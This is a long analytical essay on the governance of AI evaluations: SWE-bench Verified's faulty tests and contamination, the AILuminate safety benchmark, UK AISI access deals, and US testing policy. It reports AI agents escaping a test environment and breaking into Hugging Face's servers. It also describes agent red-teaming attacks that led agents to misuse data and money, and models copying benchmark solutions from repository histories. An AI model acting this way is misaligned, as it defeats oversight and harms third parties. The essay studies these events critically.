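The screening also narrowed what the benchmark measures. Real bug reports are often unclear, and a programmer has to work out what the user wants, but SWE-bench Verified mostly leaves out this part of the job. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *I'd like to report a terrible academic crime*, one user with years of experience with bug reports estimated that this part is often more than 80% of the trouble.

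### A correct repair that fails

One of the original tasks comes from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A function that turns documents into numbers has a setting called "copy" that should control whether it works on a copy of the user's data. A user noticed that the function ignores the setting and always behaves as if it were off, and asked, "Is there anything I am missing?"

The natural repair is to make the function obey the setting, but the project's maintainers decided to phase the setting out. Their test therefore checks that the function displays a warning, which begins "'copy' param is unused and has been deprecated since version 0.22". A model that makes the setting work fails the task. The issue doesn't mention a warning, and the maintainers settled on the wording in a discussion that the model can't see.

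### The 2026 audit

By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were the models' fault or the test's. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

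| Fault | Tasks | Share of the 138 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand details that the issue doesn't specify | 49 | 35.5% |
| Tests check for extra features that the issue doesn't mention | 26 | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 7 | 5.1% |
| Total | 82 | 59.4% |

In a task from the code checker pylint, for example, the tests require a function called "get_annotation". That name does not appear in the issue, so a model that chooses a different name fails.

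The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark. Epoch AI had earlier reviewed the public tasks and was confident that only 5% to 10% were flawed. The true share could be above 16.4%, because OpenAI audited only the tasks that o3 found difficult. If a test was loose enough to accept a wrong repair, o3 would probably have passed it, and the audit would have left that task out.

Three reviewers had checked each task in 2024 and missed these faults. In the Latent Space interview *The End of SWE-Bench Verified*, OpenAI's Olivia Watkins explained that faults are much easier to find when a reviewer can compare the tests with a strong model's attempt. No model in 2024 could produce good attempts at most of the tasks. Her colleague Mia Glaese, who had worked on the original screening, thought they should perhaps have used more reviewers.

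### What the models remembered

OpenAI first suspected contamination when its GPT-5.2 model solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one of these tasks require a parameter called "edit_only" in the web framework Django, although the issue doesn't specify it. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2.

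OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the original fix or details of the issue for some tasks. Gemini gave the exact change to Django's rule for valid usernames from the task's ID alone. GPT-5 had access to the solutions and could have given hints, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for hints. OpenAI published examples but not the number of tasks each model remembered, so the effect on scores is hard to estimate.

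Academic researchers had already found similar signs. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang and colleagues gave models only the text of an issue and asked which file contained the bug. The best result was 76% on SWE-bench Verified and 53% on projects outside SWE-bench. Prathifkumar et al. (2025) identify the model that reached 76% as o3. The gap suggests memorization, but some of it may come from general familiarity with well-known projects like Django, which would also help a programmer at work.

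Faulty tests make contamination more harmful. Suppose two equally able models each solve 90% of the 418 tasks that OpenAI did not find faulty, or 376. The first does not remember the original repairs and fails all 82 faulty tasks, so it scores 75.2%. The second remembers the required names in half of the faulty tasks and scores 83.4%, so a customer would see an eight-point lead despite the models' equal ability.

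### The replacement lasted five months

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder test from the data company Scale AI. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, reported that the test has 731 public tasks in four programming languages and announced that the center was moving its own dashboard to it. OpenAI had found some contamination in SWE-bench Pro too, but it was rarer than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model could recite a complete repair.

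In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken. AI tools first flagged 286 tasks, and five engineers then reviewed each one. The engineers judged 249 to be broken, while a separate review by AI agents and a researcher put the number at 200. This audit also looked for tests that accept incomplete repairs, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and such tests may account for some of that rise.

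Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro for another reason. It found that some models copied solutions from the projects' stored histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Epoch AI prevents this on SWE-bench Verified by deleting the later history before a model starts work, according to its page *SWE-bench Verified*. That page now labels the benchmark "Flawed" but still gives the old estimate of 5% to 10%.

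### The builders' defence

The original authors still describe a leaderboard for the test on the SWE-bench site. According to Latent Space, they put the maximum achievable score at 87% to 95%, which left models scoring around 80% room to improve. If all 82 faulty tasks were impossible without prior knowledge, the maximum would be 83.6%.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% in April 2026, so it passed at least 51 of the 82. It may have remembered the required details, or guessed them from the style of the surrounding code. To test for memorisation, Anthropic discarded tasks in which the model's repair looked memorised, using stricter and looser definitions of "memorised". *Benchmark Contamination*, a summary of Anthropic's analysis, reports that the model kept a substantial lead over its predecessors however strict the definition. This is good evidence that the model had really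 improved, but weaker evidence that 93.9% is the right score, because there would be little to detect if the model remembered one function name and wrote the rest itself.

Press (2026), another of the builders, rejects the claim that public tasks make the benchmark invalid, noting that models scored close to zero at first. The 2023 results support this view for the models of that time. Most of them did about as well on issues from 2023 as on older ones, although they had probably seen much of the older code. But later models are much larger, and their training data may include years of discussion of the benchmark, so we can infer little about them from the early scores.

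John Yang, who worked on both the original SWE-bench and the Verified version, has moved on to a different kind of test, CodeClash. Latent Space's *After SWE-bench, Code Clash & SOTA Coding Benchmarks recap* describes how models in CodeClash maintain their own programs over several rounds and compete against each other, which leaves no fixed repair to remember.

### A tested company as certifier

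The academics brought the tasks and a trusted name to the 2024 partnership, and OpenAI could pay for about 5,100 separate reviews, or ten for every task it kept. Each side would have struggled to supply the other's part alone.

OpenAI also had a conflict of interest, because it helped choose the tasks used to test its own models. One user in the forum thread argued that OpenAI "should not have been involved at all". But OpenAI published the reviewers' ratings and instructions, and every provider received the same 500 tasks. Outsiders can therefore check why a task is missing, and can test for bias by comparing how much each company's models gained when the rejected tasks were removed.

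The 2026 audits are harder to check. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) objects that OpenAI published its findings from both audits but not its verdicts on individual tasks. Without a list of the 82 faulty tasks, nobody else can compute a score on the other 418. OpenAI also chose the 138 tasks based on failures by its own model, o3. Deleting the faulty ones and keeping the benchmark would probably have helped o3 more than a rival that had failed on different tasks. This did not affect any model's rank because OpenAI gave up the whole benchmark.

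Some users suspected that OpenAI had timed its rejection of SWE-bench Pro to its own advantage. Sina's *双标?! 刚被 Grok4.5 反超，OpenAI 立刻推翻自己曾经主推的 AI 编码基准* (2026), a repost of a Chinese blog article, reports complaints that the rejection came just after xAI's Grok 4.5 had overtaken OpenAI on the test. OpenAI was also about to release GPT-5.6 Sol. The timing alone proves little, and the February decision is evidence against the suspicion, since OpenAI then recommended a test on which Google's Gemini 3 was ahead of its own models. Still, a provider that audits a benchmark privately learns of its faults before its competitors do and can decide when to announce them. An outside auditor with a fixed publication date would remove that advantage.

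OpenAI couldn't make anyone else retire the benchmark. Anthropic kept reporting scores on it, and the benchmark's builders kept their leaderboard. Others took OpenAI's verdict seriously because of its evidence and reputation.

### Public tasks and contamination

Making the tasks public helped people find errors. OpenAI credits Tao Lin with first pointing out many of the faults in the original SWE-bench, and anyone can confirm the pylint example by comparing the issue with the tests. But OpenAI published its audit of SWE-bench Verified 18 months after the benchmark's release, about as long as it took Epoch to find the errors in FrontierMath's private problems. Access to the tasks was not enough to find these errors, since both audits also relied on experts and strong models.

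Keeping the list of 500 tasks secret would have prevented only some of the contamination. The repairs were on GitHub before SWE-bench existed, so a provider that trained a model on Django's history would have included them anyway. Publishing the list probably added to the contamination by spreading copies and discussion of those repairs.

Jimenez and colleagues had planned to avoid contamination by adding tasks created after a model's training date. This would keep models from recalling solutions seen in training, but it would not remove unfair tests. Screening for those at the 2024 rate of ten reviews per task kept would take about 5,000 reviews for each new set of 500 tasks.

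Providers have partly turned to their own private tests. Ganhotra notes that when OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it reported a score of 73.1% on an internal coding benchmark and disclosed nothing about the tasks. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether that benchmark rejects correct repairs. The SWE-bench team chose a compromise for SWE-bench Multimodal, a later benchmark of tasks that involve images. According to SWE-bench's project notes, developers submit their results to the team, which keeps the scoring of the final test private.

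## AILuminate: a safety benchmark run by an industry and academic consortium

AILuminate grades chatbots on how rarely they give dangerous or otherwise unacceptable answers. MLCommons, a nonprofit consortium, released it on 4 December 2024, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024). University researchers and many competing providers helped design AILuminate, whereas FrontierMath had a single corporate sponsor.

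### Who pays and who decides

MLCommons began in 2020 and grew out of MLPerf, a community that compares the speed of AI systems. It has more than 125 members, whose fees help fund it. MLCommons' *Get Involved* lists annual fees of $90,000 for companies with at least 500 employees and $18,000 for those with 10 to 499. Companies also pay a joining fee equal to their annual fee, so a large company paid $180,000 in its first year, before an increase MLCommons announced for June 2025. Professors can join for free and vote. Nonprofits and government bodies of similar size pay the same as companies but cannot vote.

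MLCommons' *Leadership* lists nine directors. Seven work for companies, including Google, Meta, Nvidia and Intel. Of the other two, one is a Harvard professor and one works for MLCommons. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes the board as balanced between academia, small companies and large ones, but the balance is mostly between companies of different sizes.

A working group designed the benchmark. According to MLCommons' *AI Risk & Reliability*, anyone can volunteer, and the group meets for half an hour a week. Its two chairs are Joaquin Vanschoren, a professor at Eindhoven University of Technology, and Peter Mattson, a Google engineer who is also the president of MLCommons. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* lists participants from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and from Stanford, Oxford and Cambridge.

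For the first full version, volunteers led eight teams, and the group decided design questions, such as which hazards to test, by consensus. MLCommons' contractors made most of the business and infrastructure decisions. Consensus lets people from organisations that pay nothing influence the design, but companies probably have more influence than professors who volunteer alongside their teaching, because companies can pay engineers to attend meetings and draft proposals.

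### From a dangerous prompt to a verdict

AILuminate covers 12 categories of hazard. Five, including violent crime, suicide and weapons of mass destruction, could lead to physical harm. Another five, including hate, defamation and breaches of privacy, usually cause other kinds of harm. The remaining two, sexual content and specialised advice, are a problem only in some settings.

Three contractors wrote most of the prompts. MLCommons divided them at random into a practice set and a hidden official set, each with 12,000 prompts, or 1,000 per hazard. Some prompts imitate a user who asks outright for something harmful, and others imitate one who knows a few tricks, such as claiming to be an AI safety researcher. MLCommons also keeps prompts in reserve that it can add to the official set to check whether models have adapted to the old ones.

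The chatbot answers each prompt once, and an automated evaluator decides whether the answer violates the written standard. The standard allows a chatbot to write a scene in which one bank robber encourages another, but not to encourage the user to rob a bank. For medical, legal, financial and electoral advice, the standard requires only a disclaimer. An answer that gives the wrong dose of a painkiller could therefore pass if it recommends seeing a doctor, and one that gives the right dose would fail if it had no disclaimer. The grade for specialised advice has low construct validity as a measure of whether the advice is safe to follow.

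The evaluator combines the verdicts of several language models. MLCommons trained some of them on answers that three people had each labelled, with the majority deciding. It also adjusts how cautious each model is, using the entropy of its verdict:

H = −Σ p log p

Here p is the probability that the model assigns to each label, "safe" and "unsafe". The entropy is 0.06 when the model assigns a 99% probability to "safe", and 0.67 when it assigns 60%, close to the maximum of 0.69. If MLCommons treats uncertain "safe" verdicts as violations, the evaluator misses fewer dangerous answers but flags more harmless ones.

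MLCommons does not disclose which models make up its evaluator. A provider that had the evaluator could use it to screen its chatbot's answers and get a perfect score, even if the chatbot were not perfectly safe. But outsiders therefore can't check whether a provider's own model helps to grade its chatbot. The candidates included Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma, and both companies' chatbots take the test. Combining several models limits any favouritism.

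### Working out a grade

The score is the percentage of answers that the evaluator labels as violations. Most grades depend on how this compares with the score of a reference system:

relative ratio = the chatbot's score / the reference score

To set the reference score, MLCommons takes the two safest models with fewer than 15 billion parameters and fairly open weights, and uses the worse of their two scores. Suppose they score 1.2% and 1.6%, so the reference is 1.6%, or 192 violations in 12,000 answers. A chatbot with 240 violations scores 2.0%. Its ratio is 2.0/1.6, or 1.25, and it gets a "Good":

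| Grade | Rule | Violations in 12,000 answers, in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Score of 0.1% or less | 0–12 |
| Very Good | Ratio of 0.5 or less | 13–96 |
| Good | Ratio between 0.5 and 1.5 | 97–287 |
| Fair | Ratio from 1.5 to just under 3 | 288–575 |
| Poor | Ratio of 3 or more | 576 or more |

If safer small models later bring the reference down to 1.0%, the chatbot will have a ratio of 2.0 and drop to "Fair" without having changed. Ghosh and colleagues intend this, because they want expectations to rise as the technology improves. The changing reference also means that a "Good" from one version of the benchmark may not match a "Good" from another.

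Grades for individual hazards are less certain than the overall grade because each uses only 1,000 prompts. With 240 violations in 12,000 answers overall, the 95% interval around the chatbot's score runs from about 1.75% to 2.25%, all within "Good". With 20 violations in 1,000 answers for a single hazard, the interval runs from about 1.1% to 2.9%, which covers both "Good" and "Fair" even if the reference score is exact.

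### What the evaluator gets wrong

Ghosh and colleagues consider evaluator error the largest source of uncertainty they have observed. They designed the evaluator to miss as few violations as possible, so it often flags acceptable answers, which they call a "high false-unsafe rate". Their discussion of uncertainty describes both error rates in words and charts the effect on grades, but gives no figure for either rate. They acknowledge that the margin of error can span several grades.

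They argue that evaluator errors affect grades much less than scores, because the evaluator also flags too many of the reference system's answers. These errors offset each other best when a chatbot is about as safe as the reference. Suppose the evaluator catches every violation but also flags 1% of acceptable answers. A chatbot with a true violation rate of 0.4% would measure 1.4%, and a reference with a true rate of 1.6% would measure 2.6%. The true ratio of 0.25 corresponds to a "Very Good" grade, but the measured ratio of 0.54 gives a "Good". For the same reason, a chatbot with a true ratio of 3 would rise from "Poor" to "Fair".

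The shared error gives no protection at the top grade, "Excellent", which depends only on the chatbot's own score. With a false-unsafe rate of 1%, even a flawless chatbot would have about 120 answers flagged, ten times the limit. MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* reports that no system has received an "Excellent" for safety. The chatbots may not be safe enough, but the evaluator's errors could also be preventing them from earning the grade.

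### Limits of a single question

AILuminate tests one question and one answer at a time, so it misses users who work towards a dangerous request over several messages. Cisco (2026) compared the success rates of single-message and multi-message attacks. The difference ranged from 35 percentage points in one direction for Amazon's Nova Lite to 55 points in the other for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Cisco sells AI security products, so it gains when customers worry about attacks, but differences this large and in both directions suggest that a single-question test cannot replace a longer one.

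Testing with fixed prompts also understates what skilled attackers can do. PRISM Eval, a company that worked with MLCommons, built a tool that adapts its prompts to the model under attack. In a preliminary study, the prompts' effectiveness rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps.

The benchmark doesn't measure whether answers are useful, so a chatbot could do well by refusing every request. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* calls such a system possible but an outlier. It seems more likely that a provider would make its chatbot refuse many harmless questions about medicine or law to improve its grade.

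MLCommons has been fairly open about such weaknesses. While building an earlier version, its developers listed problems that could give people a false sense of safety. That list inspired BenchRisk, a general catalogue of ways benchmarks fail, described in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025). Ghosh and colleagues publish the AILuminate developers' answers to an early form of the BenchRisk questionnaire, including unflattering ones. For example, the developers had not searched the web for copies of their prompts or compared the prompts statistically with those real users send.

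### Rules for training, testing and publishing

Providers can prepare with three unofficial tests before taking the official one, according to MLCommons' *Technical Users*:

| Test | Prompts | Evaluator | May the provider publish the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demo | 1,200, public | Open-source | No |
| Offline practice | 12,000, practice set | Open-source | No |
| Online practice | 12,000, practice set | MLCommons' private one | No |
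| Official | 12,000, hidden | MLCommons' private one | Yes |

A provider can run many versions of a chatbot through the practice tests and submit the best one, much as providers do with private variants on Arena. AILuminate's official test uses different prompts, so luck with the practice prompts doesn't carry over to the published grade. But a version that exploits blind spots in the private evaluator would keep its advantage, because the online practice test and the official test use the same evaluator.

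MLCommons asks providers not to train on the practice prompts. It also forbids them from studying the hazard categories and then tuning a system to selectively refuse questions on those topics. This rule is hard to apply, since teaching a chatbot to refuse requests for bomb recipes is ordinary safety work. The principle is that a technique should improve real safety as much as it improves the score.

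The advertised system must have the same weights, system prompt and safety features as the tested one. Under such a rule, Meta could not have used the experimental Llama 4's score to advertise the downloadable version. MLCommons relies on technical checks and periodic declarations from providers, and it can permanently ban a system for breaking the rules, even by accident.

During the official test, the hidden prompts may pass through the provider's own servers. MLCommons asks providers not to record them, and it gives providers a grade report without a list of the failed prompts. This protects the test but makes a grade difficult to contest, because a provider that disagrees can write to MLCommons, but MLCommons holds all the evidence.

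MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* prohibit anyone from publishing unofficial results or comparing AILuminate grades with the results of other benchmarks. The first rule stops a provider from advertising a lucky practice run, but it also stops a university researcher from reporting that a chatbot did badly on the demo prompts. The second makes it harder to check the grades' construct validity against other safety tests.

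The rules leave some room for companies to disclose results selectively. For the launch, MLCommons chose the most prominent providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and worked with each to pick one leading model and one that was cheaper or more accessible. Companies that sponsored the benchmark could choose whether to appear in the results. A sponsor that knew its grade before choosing could have hidden a bad one. MLCommons could prevent this by requiring companies to commit to publishing their grades before testing starts.

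### Whether the tested companies set an easy pass mark

MLCommons describes "Good" as the minimum acceptable level of safety for a general-purpose chatbot. People from the companies that have to reach this level helped set it. Under the agreed rule, a chatbot can produce almost 50% more violations than the reference and still pass, and at least two small open models will always pass. The threshold is based on what the industry can currently achieve, not on how much harm unsafe answers would do. A school may therefore find a 2% violation rate on questions about self-harm unacceptable, even if every competing chatbot does worse.

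MLCommons replies that its directors have a duty to the organisation, that several outside contractors write the prompts, and that companies have "little to no long-term incentive" to cheat. Involving many rival companies also offers some protection. For example, if Google's staff proposed a definition of hate speech that suited Gemini's usual answers and failed Claude's, Anthropic's staff would have good reason to object. OpenAI's contract for FrontierMath gave no competitor a similar opportunity to object.

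Rival companies are much less likely to restrain one another when their interests coincide. All of them benefit from a pass mark that most of their chatbots can reach, and from leaving out hazards that none of them handles well. The academics in the group don't share these interests, but they need the companies' money and cooperation to keep the benchmark running. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that they held no public comment period, which could have brought in objections from people outside the group.

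None of this shows that the companies made the test easy. The narrow scope may have more to do with cost, since long conversations and medical accuracy are hard to grade automatically. A panel with no members from the tested companies could test the objection by setting its own thresholds and counting how many grades change. If the panel allowed no more violations than the reference, the chatbot with a ratio of 1.25 would fail.

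### New versions and the assurance programme

MLCommons (2025) added French in version 1.1, announced at the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025. At a summit in Singapore in late May, MLCommons (2025) released trial tests in Chinese with the AI Verify Foundation, a nonprofit owned by a Singapore government agency. It also announced a partnership with the Indian trade association Nasscom. By mid-2026, MLCommons listed Chinese as part of the benchmark in one place and as still in development in another. It offered public results only in English and French.

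MLCommons has also built a draft benchmark for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. It measures how much a system's safety falls under attack. All 39 models it tested did worse under attack than on the ordinary safety test. MLCommons removed the models' names from the results, as it does for all benchmarks in development. This protects providers from being judged on an unfinished test, but buyers can't use the results to choose between models.

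Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites both sets of results and notes that several leading models received "Good" or "Very Good" under normal use. MLCommons also wants companies to use the grades when choosing AI suppliers. In February 2026, MLCommons (2026) announced a Global Assurance Program backed by KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm. The program is meant to complement ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard that covers how organisations should manage AI but doesn't specify what test results a model should achieve.

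The programme will let developers run private benchmarks before a release, for practice and for an official result. It will also help partners develop versions for particular regions and industries, and turn results into a risk label for people without technical training. Google and Microsoft could then put the label on their products while backing the scheme that awards it. A simple label would also make it easier to overlook the margin of error. If a chatbot's margin covers both "Good" and "Fair", the label should show both, especially when a buyer has made "Good" a condition of the contract.

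## Government institutes as partners: access to models and limits on publication

Companies helped write the AILuminate standard, but none of them has to give MLCommons a model without its safeguards. Some companies do give such models to the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government body that studies the risks of advanced AI.

In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, published under the institute's original name, the government gave two reasons for running such tests itself. Developers have no common standard for testing their own models, and tests related to national security require very sensitive knowledge. To judge whether a chatbot's answer about a pathogen is dangerous, for example, a grader has to know which details a weapons programme would need.

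### How the institute gets models

No British law requires a provider to hand over a model. The voluntary arrangement grew out of the November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, where, according to UK AISI, 11 countries and companies including Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to collaborate on safety evaluations. UK AISI now lists "priority access to top models" among the resources available to its staff.

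Government institutes can get much deeper access to models than paying customers do. When UK AISI tested the safeguards of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI supplied "helpful-only" versions, which don't refuse harmful requests. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the testers could also read the reasoning of the system that monitors conversations for danger. UK AISI also says that OpenAI and Anthropic provided non-public tools and details of their safeguards.

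A helpful-only version lets testers measure a model's abilities separately from its refusals. If a public chatbot refuses 99 of 100 dangerous requests, its safeguards are working fairly well, but testers still don't know how much help the model could give someone who got past them.

OpenAI benefits too. The institute found more than a dozen weaknesses, and OpenAI fixed products and retrained filters in response. A company that stopped cooperating would lose this expert help, which gives the institute some bargaining power.

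The UK government tests Anthropic's models but also hopes for the company's help. According to the government, its Sovereign AI unit negotiated an agreement with Anthropic that covers the use of AI in public services and scientific research, and the government planned similar agreements with other leading AI companies. This gives the government a conflict of interest, even if the institute's testers never meet the people who negotiate the partnerships.

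### What stays confidential

The trade association techUK (2024) reported that the institute would keep the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation. The institute would publish selected results but restrict proprietary information and anything sensitive for national security. It did not intend its evaluations to certify a system as safe or unsafe.

Each restriction is reasonable, but readers can't tell which one explains a particular gap. If a report has no results on cyberattacks, the institute may be withholding details that would help criminals, the provider may have called the results a trade secret, or the institute may not have run such a test. The institute could give the reason for each omission without revealing anything dangerous.

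Public accounts also leave unclear whether a provider can read the findings before publication, and what it can do if it dislikes them. A provider whose approval is required can block a bad result, whereas one given two weeks to correct factual errors and repair a weakness can only delay it briefly, and that delay probably makes users safer. With FrontierMath, the public learned the terms of OpenAI's contract only after a contractor complained.

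UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that Canada's institute argues for being open about an evaluation's purpose and methods while keeping hazardous test data secret. The institute calls this "selective disclosure". It is much less worrying than withholding bad results, because an evaluator can decide before it has any results which kinds of data are too hazardous to publish.

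### A benchmark built from 1.8 million attacks

The institute can be more open when it works on a public project. For *Security challenges in AI agent deployment*, Zou, Lin and colleagues invited the public to make 22 AI agents break their rules in 44 realistic scenarios. Participants submitted 1.8 million attacks, and more than 60,000 succeeded, leading agents to access data without permission, make illicit financial transactions or breach regulations.

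Gray Swan, which hosted the competition, sells AI security tools, so it gains if companies worry about insecure agents. Its founders Andy Zou, Zico Kolter and Matt Fredrikson are among the 17 authors, who also include institute staff and academics from Carnegie Mellon and Oxford. Kolter also joined OpenAI's board in 2024, so readers have reason to check how OpenAI's agents scored.

The institute's summary of the study does not identify who paid for the competition or who keeps the full set of attacks. Who keeps the attacks matters because a provider that received all 1.8 million could train on them to strengthen its agents, much as providers can train on prompts from Arena.

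Only about 3.3% of the attacks succeeded, yet nearly all the agents broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts. The chance of at least one success rises with repeated attempts, as it did in Arena's safety test. If each attempt had an independent 3.3% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once.

The researchers then selected high-impact attacks to form the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark and ran it on 19 models. An ART score measures how well a model resists attacks that have already worked on some agent, which could favour agents that weren't in the competition. Suppose 1,000 attacks succeeded against agent A, but half depended on a peculiarity of A. If the researchers ran them again, A might fail all 1,000, while an equally weak agent from outside the competition would fail about 500. Zou and colleagues found that attacks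 often worked on several models, so the actual advantage is probably smaller than in this example.

Zou and colleagues also found that an agent's resistance had little to do with its size, its general ability or the computing power it used to answer, so a buyer can't assume the model at the top of a capability leaderboard is the most secure. The researchers released the benchmark, which lets outsiders check such findings but also exposes it to contamination.

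### When institutes test the same model

The international network of government institutes, founded in 2024, has ten members, including the UK, the US, the EU, Japan and Kenya. In November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the network's first joint exercise. They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, on whether it invented facts absent from a supplied text, and on several languages. Anyone could download the model, so the institutes did not need privileged access.

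The institutes reported that small differences in method could affect the results. For example, if a model has an independent 30% chance of solving a task on each attempt, an institute that allows one attempt will report a success rate of 30%, while one that allows five and counts the best will report 83%. Both figures would be right, but a newspaper that compared them might conclude that one institute had tested a far more dangerous model.

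Later exercises extended the joint testing to more languages and to AI agents. Testers of agents must make even more choices, such as which tools to provide and how long the agent may work. According to UK AISI, the network's 2026 guidance therefore covers the settings testers use to produce answers and the criteria they use to score them.

Confidential methods make it harder to explain why institutes' results differ. If one institute published a 30% success rate and another 83%, outsiders would need to know how many attempts each had allowed. The institutes could share this privately, but a provider could still quote whichever figure suited it. Publishing the number of attempts would not reveal any test questions.

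### Early access in the United States

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), it calls for a classified process to benchmark models' cyber abilities and identify "covered frontier models". The National Security Agency administers these benchmarks, as Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) notes. The order also calls for a voluntary framework that gives the government and "trusted partners" early access to covered models to strengthen their defences.

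Lawyers and lobbyists disagree about when the government's access to models starts under the executive order. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the government gets a model up to 30 days before other trusted partners. A draft from May had allowed 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14. Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026) instead describes a review 30 days before public release.

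The choice of reading could greatly change when the government gets a model. Suppose a provider gives a model to partners on 1 March and to the public on 1 April. The government could start testing on 30 January under BGR's reading, but under Crowell & Moring's it would get the model on 2 March, a day after the partners.

Observers also disagree about whether the framework is really voluntary. The White House points out that the order expressly rules out any mandatory licence. But on 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them until 1 July. Two weeks after the controls began, OpenAI limited its preview of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) argues that the treatment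 of Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other provider. *What Should Be Done* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) also calls the programme involuntary in practice.

The sequence is good evidence of pressure, since OpenAI's chief executive publicly called the limited launch "bad news". It is weaker evidence that the government punished Anthropic for refusing to take part in the framework, because officials finished the framework seven weeks after they imposed the controls. The Center for American Progress also accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

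### What the administration withheld

The administration has not published the framework. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for it on 1 September under the Freedom of Information Act. Writing for the plaintiff in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) says officials also had not disclosed the participating companies or the legal basis. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the government then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

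In a letter of 30 October, the government listed 30 records totalling 60 pages and withheld all of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) sets out its grounds:

| Records | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July 2026 | 7 | National security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and privileged advice or deliberation |
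| A draft executive order from May | 7 | Privileged advice or deliberation |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners | 46 | National security, the same 2015 law, and confidential business information |

The government said that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". This is plausible for the list of partners, because an attacker would want to know who holds an unreleased model. It is less plausible for every line of the framework, which presumably includes ordinary rules about deadlines and who may apply. The government says it cannot separate out any part for release. A judge could read the seven pages privately and decide whether any part can be released.

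Protect Democracy had asked for the framework, the documents naming trusted partners, the legal authority, and the terms for joining a related cybersecurity clearinghouse. Even if it wins access to all of these, the public will learn the rules for testing but not how any model performed.

CAISI, the American institute that agreed in May to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and has no permanent leader. Its annual budget is $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

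Two former officials said that the administration had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others expect the center to gain influence and perhaps money. In August, members of Congress were already asking why the reports had stopped. There is no public evidence that a provider demanded that they stop, and OpenAI had called for more money and support for the center.

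### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Private evaluators depend on providers too, and especially on the employees who talk to them. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate an incident in which a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR published a detailed report in late August 2026.

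About a month later, OpenAI fired the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak wrote that OpenAI cited the way he communicated with METR, without giving details, and that talking to METR was his job. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) also reports on a letter from the three to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI systems and, according to the letter, had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

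OpenAI rejects this account. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), the company said a thorough investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out, and that its work requires a high degree of trust.

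Parts of both accounts could be true. Korbak's job could have been to talk to METR, and he could still have sent it something that company policy barred him from sharing. A company that gives outsiders access to unreleased models and security details needs such policies. But a vague policy, or one that the company applies only after an embarrassing report, would discourage employees from answering an evaluator's questions. Someone neutral would need to compare the researchers' messages with the policy in force at the time. OpenAI has not said publicly what the researchers shared.

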